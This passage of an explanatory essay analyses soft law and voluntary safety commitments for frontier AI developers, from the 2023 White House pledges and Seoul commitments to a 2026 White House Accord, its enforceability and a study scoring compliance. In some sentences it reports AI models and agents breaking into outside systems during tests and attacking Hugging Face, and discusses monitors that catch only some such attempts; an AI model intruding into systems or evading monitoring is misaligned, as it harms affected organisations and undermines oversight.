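# Non-binding instruments and networks in governing frontier AI developers

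## Binding and non-binding rules for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments influence these companies partly through law, but they also rely heavily on working relationships and on texts that no court can enforce, such as public promises, arrangements for testing models before release, technical standards and codes of practice. Scholars call these non-binding rules soft law, in contrast to hard law, such as ordinary statutes.

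"Frontier" has more than one meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A dangerous model that newer ones have surpassed would still count as frontier under the first definition but not necessarily under the second. Legislators need criteria they can measure. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1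 billion.

### Why governments find these companies hard to command

One problem with binding rules is that a statute can take years to pass, and a developer may release several models in that time. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so a legislature cannot be sure in advance what it should forbid. Even a strong law may take effect late. In the first week of December 2026, three members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft above its rivals, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

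Developers also hold much of the knowledge that a regulator would need. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The state has some knowledge of its own. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified procedure for measuring what models can do in cyberattack and defence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and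 the security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Fear of rival states can make a government reluctant to burden its own AI industry, but it can also make it quick to restrain a single company. The Associated Press reports that Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. Yet in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use certain of its models. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

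These arguments count against detailed rules but not, by themselves, against binding ones. Schuett and colleagues accept the points about speed and expertise and still recommend that lawmakers begin by mandating high-level principles, with regulators and third parties closely monitoring compliance, and move towards specific rules later. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, likewise call self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to give enough protection. Anyone who prefers voluntary arrangements therefore needs another premise, perhaps that companies will keep their word or that even a loosely worded legal duty would do more harm than good.

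### Government and governance

Governance is broader than government, which consists of the state bodies with power to legislate, license and punish. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, includes in governance the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. The actors it lists include states, AI companies, chip suppliers, universities, standard-setting organisations, civil society and the media. Engineers at several companies take part in governance when they settle on the same test for dangerous capabilities, as does an auditor who refuses to approve a safety report, even if no government official is involved.

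The broader term risks making the state look like just one participant among many. Officials can join discussions with companies as partners and still hold powers that no other participant has.

### Hard law, soft law and the degrees between

An influential way to tell hard law from soft comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a group that included Duncan Snidal, describe rules along three dimensions:

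- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds someone, so that courts or other legal procedures can scrutinise that party's conduct under it.
- Precision is the degree to which a rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

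Hard law scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers arrangements in which one or more of these dimensions is weak, down to the point where an arrangement has no legal character.

Each dimension is a scale. Obligation ranges from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and duties to "endeavor" to do something, to recommendations and finally texts whose drafters expressly deny any intention to bind. To illustrate precision, Abbott and colleagues contrast a ban on driving above 50 miles an hour with a ban on driving recklessly. The least precise provisions are so general that nobody could determine whether a party had complied. Delegation ranges from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, to plain bargaining.

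A rule can also rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The Sherman Act, the founding American antitrust statute, is binding but vague, and it works because courts have authority to fill in its meaning. Schuett and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, with mandatory principles under close supervision.

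A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more if they are told to drive slowly than if they are given a limit of 55.

The scheme needs some care when it is applied to companies instead of states, because companies, unlike the parties to a treaty, have a legislature above them. A developer that signs a non-binding text with its own government must consider that the same government may later write a binding one.

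### Four kinds of instrument

Governments use four kinds of non-binding tools with frontier developers, each meant to change a company's conduct in a different way.

- A promise, or voluntary commitment, gives officials, customers and the press a public statement to hold against the company if it acts otherwise.
- An access agreement lets a government body test a model, often before release, so that officials and the company learn of a danger while there is still time to fix the model or hold it back.
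- A technical standard offers a common method, which each company has reason to adopt as long as it expects the others to do the same.
- A code of practice turns a general aim such as "be safe" into steps that staff can carry out and outsiders can check.

The June 2026 order provides for a voluntary access agreement. Developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. In practice, the kinds of instrument overlap, since a company may promise to follow a standard or to grant access.

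### One rule written three ways

Suppose a government wants companies to test their models for cyberattack skills before release, and there are three hypothetical texts on such testing. The first is a company's pledge to test its models responsibly. The second is an industry group's code, under which the developer runs a named set of tests on the finished model, pays an outside evaluator to repeat them, and publishes both sets of results within 30 days. It opens with a statement that it creates no legal duties. The third is a statute that repeats the code's steps word for word, except that it uses "shall" instead of the present tense. It also empowers an agency to issue regulations and a court to impose fines.

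| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge | Low: a declared intention with no legal duty behind it | Low: nobody could show that the company had failed to test "responsibly" | None: the company judges itself |
| Detailed code | Lowest: the drafters expressly deny any legal effect | High: which tests, who repeats them, by when | Low: the evaluator can repeat the tests, but cannot order anything |
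| Statute | High: an unconditional legal duty | High: the same steps as in the code | High: an agency makes further rules and a court decides disputes |

The code and the statute set the same standards for the developer, but the consequences of ignoring them differ entirely. A text can therefore be precise without being binding. The code is far more precise than the pledge, yet it scores slightly lower on obligation because of its disclaimer. Abbott and colleagues place real texts in this category of high precision and low obligation, including technical standards and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security that its signatories expressly kept out of treaty law.

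The same scales apply to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). About nine weeks later the arrangement became more precise but no more binding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the January date.

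Delegation is also weak, since each company hires its own auditor and the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as the Brazilian outlet TNOnline reported in *EUA* (2026). Abbott and colleagues observed something similar among states. Where there are few courts and agencies, the parties governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves.

### Binding rules and a short timeline

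Some binding rules already apply to frontier AI developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. California has its own AI laws, and Anthropic's draft federal bill borrows language from them, according to Baker Botts. The Commerce Department based its June directive on American export control law. Frontier safety legislation in Congress was still at the proposal stage in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress, even after the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers.

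Rules for frontier AI developers have not moved steadily from non-binding to binding since 2023. In the United States, President Biden imposed binding reporting duties for the most advanced systems by executive order, but the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day. The law firm Lewis Brisbois calls the voluntary order of June 2026 a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it saw as slowing innovation.

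| Date | Event | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Several frontier developers make safety commitments to the White House | None | Schuett and colleagues |
| Late 2023 | Biden issues an executive order with reporting duties; Britain hosts the first global summit on frontier AI safety | The order binds, the summit does not | Schuett and colleagues |
| May 2024 | The EU passes its AI Act; companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | The Act binds, the commitments do not | Schuett and colleagues |
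| January 2025 | The Trump administration revokes Biden's order | The reporting duties lapse | Lewis Brisbois |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order for voluntary early access to models | None for developers | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Binding | Mondaq |
| 26 June 2026 | The department exempts certain trusted partners for one of the models | Binding, with exceptions | Mondaq |
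| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | None | Mascellino |
| 10 November 2026 | Two members of the House introduce a bill for compulsory NSA reviews before release | A proposal | MeriTalk |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and signatories set dates for carrying out the Accord | None | CNA |

Some of the non-binding texts may lead to binding rules. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised clients that the June framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the Accord legally binding. International law has precedents for tightening loose commitments. For example, states adopted a loosely worded ozone convention in 1985 and followed it with the precise Montreal Protocol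 two years later.

### Three questions to keep apart

The word "voluntary" tends to blur three questions together: whether a text is legally binding, whether joining it is a free choice, and whether it changes what a company does. The answers can come in any combination.

A lawyer can usually tell whether a text is binding by reading it. MeriTalk reports, for example, that the June 2026 order explicitly states that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

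Whether joining a non-binding scheme is a free choice depends on the circumstances around it. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, another developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mondaq's account mentions no legal order to that company and does not establish that it acted out of fear of one. The company described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a formally voluntary scheme can work much like a licensing requirement.

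Behaviour is the hardest of the three to judge because it must be compared with what the company would have done anyway. A developer can keep a promise by promising what it already does. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization because, if hard law meant law that people obey, nobody could ask whether making a rule harder improves obedience. A rule can also affect more people than its text covers. The June directive concerned access by foreign persons, but Anthropic concluded that it could not block them alone at short notice. It disabled the models for every customer, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. There is much less evidence of the Accord's effects because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

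## What companies have promised governments

The White House Accord of September 2026 is one of several texts in which AI companies have made promises at a government's invitation. Such a promise is usually called a voluntary commitment. A company makes it in public, usually to a government or under an arrangement set up by one, and no court can enforce the promise itself. A court might still punish a company for misleading its customers about the promise, or apply a statute that happens to require the same conduct.

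### Contracts, policies and principles

Governments also make binding agreements with companies. Connor Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), he describes negotiating agreements that compelled companies to do certain things or refrain from them. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A voluntary commitment may be negotiated and signed in a similar way, but it need not meet any of these requirements.

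A commitment to a government is also harder to withdraw quietly than a company's own policy, which the company writes and can rewrite alone. The government has received the promise, and other companies have often made the same one on the same day.

Statements of principle record what the signatories value but do not commit them to specific actions. In early December 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The talks began after King Charles invited participants to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British–American relations, drafted the text.

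A text's title is a poor guide to what kind of text it is. LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House text as containing commitments. The "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, five other governments and ten companies have backed, contains general language about shared responsibility. But the companies also committed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A safer approach is to check each sentence for whether a company has said it will do something, and whether anyone could tell if it had not.

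### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration published eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others joined later, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists 16 signatories by the time of the 2024 election. The companies promised to:

1. test their models through internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses;
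2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses are appropriate;
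7. prioritise research on risks to society;
8. build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges.

These promises vary in how much they demand. A reader can check whether a company has published a report on a model. Promises to "work toward", "invest" or "prioritise" specify no amount, so almost any effort would satisfy them. The promise to help with great challenges hardly restrains a company, since a developer of powerful general-purpose models already has commercial reasons to look for uses that address them.

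Commitments that referred to particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The eight promises reappear almost word for word in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists them as current best practices. The first 16 signatories came from a wider range of countries and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government later added more names to its official page for the commitments, which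 it last updated on 7 February 2025.

The main addition was a promise to publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Each company assesses the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it, then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is enough, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

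Neither White House text contains a promise this strong. The promise's strength depends on the thresholds, however, and each company sets its own, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". One developer might treat a model as intolerable once it gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen, while another might do so only when a model can design a new pathogen unaided. Under the same promise, the first developer could then be obliged to stop work on a model that the second was free to release.

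The promises of openness also have gaps. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks "if at all", so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

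The Seoul text set a deadline, which the 2023 text had not. Each company was to publish its framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, though the quality of the frameworks is harder to judge.

### The text of the 2026 Accord

Trump signed the 2026 "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which had both signed the Biden commitments, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026).

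The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text at length. It has four layers:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend.) The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
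- **An internal checking team.** Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

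Each layer of oversight checks those below it. Both the internal team and the external auditor ask whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends them to do. Suppose a company builds a monitor and expects it to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems. If the monitor catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. The auditor could appeal to the aim of preventing hacking altogether, but the text contains no measure of success. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

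### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The Accord introduces its four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement" them. Martin writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. A company that hired no auditor could still believe that every company should have one. Martin finds "will", which describes conduct that either happens or does not, only at the end, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". On this reading, the Accord's firmest commitment is to hold meetings, and such meetings raise antitrust questions.

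As The Western Journal quotes the statement, the signatories believe that the controls and audits are critical "regardless of whether this is required", and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". In the second quotation, "this" refers to implementing the controls and audits. Martin is right that the key sentence is oddly weak, but the companies did promise to do more than meet, though without a date or a measure of success.

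News reports obscured the difference, each using wording that fits part of the text. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), wrote that the companies "would implement" robust controls. Business Standard said they had committed to working with an outside auditor, while Hindustan Times said only that they were "expected" to do so.

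None of the Accord's four layers places outside experts permanently inside the companies, and claiming that the Accord does so is a more serious error. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay in mid-September. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to them. An evaluator who works inside a company every day may see things that a visiting auditor misses, so the two arrangements are not interchangeable. Altman's pledge remains a promise by OpenAI, but signing the Accord did not commit the other signatories to it.

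| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by late 2024 | 16 at first, with later additions | 6 |
| Main duties | Test models, share information, protect weights, report on capabilities | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, hold back a model that safeguards cannot make tolerable | Run internal controls, have insiders and an outsider check them, report to a board committee |
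| Typical verbs | "work toward", "invest", "publicly report" | "will", "should", "commit not to" | "believe", "should", "are committed to"; "will" for the meetings |
| Who verifies | Nobody in particular | Mainly the company, with outsiders "if at all" | An internal team and an auditor or evaluator |
| Deadline | None | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None in the text; the White House announced dates in December |
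| Sanction | None | None | None |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined all three texts, but the later promises were not always stricter. The Accord is more specific than its predecessors about who should check a company's work. It is less specific than the Seoul text about when a company must stop, since it contains no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. As the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed, it also does not mention slowing development, which Amodei had called for two weeks earlier.

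### The December milestones

The meeting of 3 December 2026 gave the Accord its first deadlines. The White House announced four milestones, whose wording CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quote between them:

| Due | Milestone | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
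| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor alignment | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The milestones cover all four layers, and most are worded more firmly than "should". But for the technical controls, the companies have to produce only a plan by the end of December, and that plan may schedule the controls themselves for months or years later. The order is also a little odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due and will at first have little to audit against. Perhaps the companies want the auditor's help in writing the standards.

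Outsiders can most easily check the roadmap, because the companies promised to announce it. To check the other promises, they may have to rely on what the companies or the White House choose to reveal. The published wording is also the White House's account of what the companies agreed to, so a company could later say it understood the agreement differently.

### What could give an unenforceable promise force

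Breaking a public promise can damage a company's reputation if people find out, but broken AI safety promises can be hard to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* (2026) notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also reports that when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, some of the affected organisations never noticed. If the victims of a break-in can miss it, the public is unlikely to notice when a company runs an internal control badly.

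A bank buying access to a model could write the developer's voluntary promise of an external audit into the purchase contract, and could then sue if the developer broke it. Small customers, who accept standard terms, lack the leverage to do this.

Investors can push a company toward safety, since they may fear the lawsuits and lost sales that would follow a serious accident. A company that repeats a safety promise in a share prospectus also risks claims from investors if the statement proves false. But investors also want growth, which can push the company the other way. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025, while its revenue grew more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. Such a company will find it hard to move money and computing power from capability to safety unless safety is also profitable.

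In the United States, the most direct legal way to enforce these promises is through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. Broadly, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their decisions. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC could punish companies that break their promises under the Accord.

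If a signatory advertised its model as independently audited but had never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If the company said only that it has "robust internal controls", the agency would first have to establish what a reasonable customer takes "robust" to mean. It is also unclear whether consumers were the audience, since the companies signed the Accord with the president. The text helps the FTC somewhat on this point because it refers to developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public".

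This legal route also discourages exact promises, because they make it easier to prove that a company broke its word. A cautious company lawyer therefore has good reason to prefer "believe" and "should". Officials will review the December dates at meetings, but the dates also give a regulator something definite to compare with a company's advertising. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such a case against companies that had signed a text with the sitting president. State attorneys general, who have their own consumer laws, might be more willing to act.

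### "Morally binding" on whom, and to whom?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Critics mocked the phrase, but people ordinarily think that a promise creates a moral duty even when no court will enforce it. An ordinary promise also has a recipient, who can insist that it be kept, complain if it is broken, or release the other party from it. It is much less clear who can do these things under the Accord.

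The companies may owe the duty to the president, who arranged the text and signed it. If so, he can also release them from it, and his successor may not care whether they keep it. A promise that lapses with a change of president looks more like a favour to an administration than a duty to the public. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories of the Biden commitments whether they would keep them under Trump. Inflection AI said that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on the companies.

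The signatories might instead owe the duty to one another, as the words "joint commitment" suggest. A company that pays for serious audits has a grievance against a rival that does not, but it may be reluctant to complain if its own record is imperfect.

The text's stated purpose is "a safe future for everyone", which most naturally suggests that the promises are made to the public. But the public is badly placed to complain, because it may never see the audits and none of the four layers creates a complaints procedure. Reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna to have auditors report to a federal agency, which would partly fix this. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied in effect that existing laws would already punish neglect.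 People who suffer harm can sue under ordinary law. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on the platform Hugging Face. But such cases are about harm, so a company could neglect its controls for years before anyone had grounds to sue.

Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Such a body could receive complaints and press companies for answers. The Accord's four layers give it no power to see an audit or order a repair, so for now it would have to rely on the president's attention and the government's other powers.

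### A hard case for the word "voluntary"

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. Their commitments resemble those in the Western texts. For example, the companies promised to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. The alliance is formally an industry body, but it works closely with a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Chinese rules already required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

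These commitments are legally voluntary, but it is less clear that a company could comfortably have refused them. A developer that needs official approval for its next product has reason to sign whatever a body close to the state proposes, even without a threat. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the signatures which companies agreed with the text and which signed out of caution. Zhipu.ai had less reason to worry when it signed the Seoul commitments, since Britain and South Korea have far less power over a Chinese company than Beijing does.

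The United States differs only in degree, because its government also holds powers over the companies that signed the Accord. It used such powers over Anthropic in the export order of June 2026.

### The dispute over such pledges

Londoño calls the Accord a positive step in many ways because it sets out a path toward self-regulation that companies can adapt as the technology changes, but he regrets that the government's role remains undefined. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. A statute that required today's tests might keep companies working on the wrong ones.

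James Poulos offers a quite different defence in Blaze Media's *It's a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly uneventful*. He thinks a written code tempts people to confuse compliance with doing right and lets executives shift their responsibility onto the rules, while a bare pledge gives them no such excuse. He has a point, since companies do sometimes satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. But his argument depends on executives feeling responsible for failures that nobody else can see. It also fits poorly with the Accord, which consists almost entirely of controls, auditors and committees.

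Critics raised two kinds of objection, the first about the drafting. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI law, complained that the Accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies may define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach. Better drafting could answer much of this criticism, and the December milestones began to do so.

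Martin's main objection would apply even if the Accord were better drafted. Even if every chief executive sincerely agrees that companies should slow down to work on safety, he argues, whether they will depends on whether a safety failure hurts a company more than falling behind in the race. The Accord does not change how much harm either would do to a company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

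The Accord looks weak compared with a well-designed statute, but it is probably a small improvement on having no agreement. The improvement may be very small, since the Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before. The signatories wrote that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Legislators will have some experience to draw on if the signatories carry out the audits in the meantime. If the audits don't happen, the Accord could still make legislation seem less urgent, which would leave the public worse off than with no Accord.

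## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

It is too early to judge the 2026 Accord, so the evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from the 2023 and 2024 texts and the companies' own safety frameworks. Keeping a promise can mean several things. A company might, for example, promise a government that it will protect its model weights from theft by its own staff.

- Disclosure means that the company tells the public what it has done, for instance that it monitors how employees use the weights.
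- Compliance means that the monitoring exists and matches the promise.
- Causation means that the company monitors its staff because of the promise and would otherwise have done less.
- Effectiveness means that an employee who tries to steal the weights is now less likely to succeed.

Disclosure, compliance, changed conduct and reduced risk do not always go together. A company may announce a programme against insider theft that exists only on paper, or run a good one and keep quiet to avoid helping thieves. It may comply fully by continuing what it had already done for years. It may also change its conduct because of the promise but reduce the danger very little, if thieves are more likely to hack in from outside. Published scores of AI companies mostly measure disclosure, because outsiders can see it, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of compliance or safety.

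### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, producing 480 scores. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

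OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only in July 2024.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every listed kind of risk |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
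| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | No frontier developer earned all three points |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Companies without audio or image models received full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published evaluations of severe risks |
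| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology |

Wang and colleagues report an overall average of 52% in the abstract on the conference's website, 54% in the abstract of the printed paper, and 53.3% in the paper's results. These differences hardly matter, but the average falls to 49% if each commitment, rather than each indicator, counts equally.

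Wang and colleagues summarise the weight security result as an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed results give an average of 22.9%, with ten at zero. The difference comes from Palantir. The scorers decided that it did not develop frontier models and gave it all three points by default, but their text still lists it among the companies at zero.

Default points also account for much of the high score for marking AI-generated content. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84%.

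### How one score arises

In 2023 the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" that would match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues tested only whether each company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Two of the researchers independently scored each company, recording a source and a quotation for each decision. The whole team discussed and settled any disagreements.

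Anthropic earned the point because its published security standard indicated that it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI did not, because the scorers found no evidence of one. They also found no evidence of one specifically covering Amazon's Nova models. Salesforce received zero because, although it sells insider threat detection to its customers, it had not clearly said that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

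This point is worth a third of a company's score for weight security. If OpenAI already had a programme, one convincing sentence about it would have raised that score from 67% to 100% without making the weights any safer. The test also leaves out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, so the point Anthropic received does not show that its programme was any good.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children" that didn't say how. Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.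 The scorers had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal.

### What the scores cannot show

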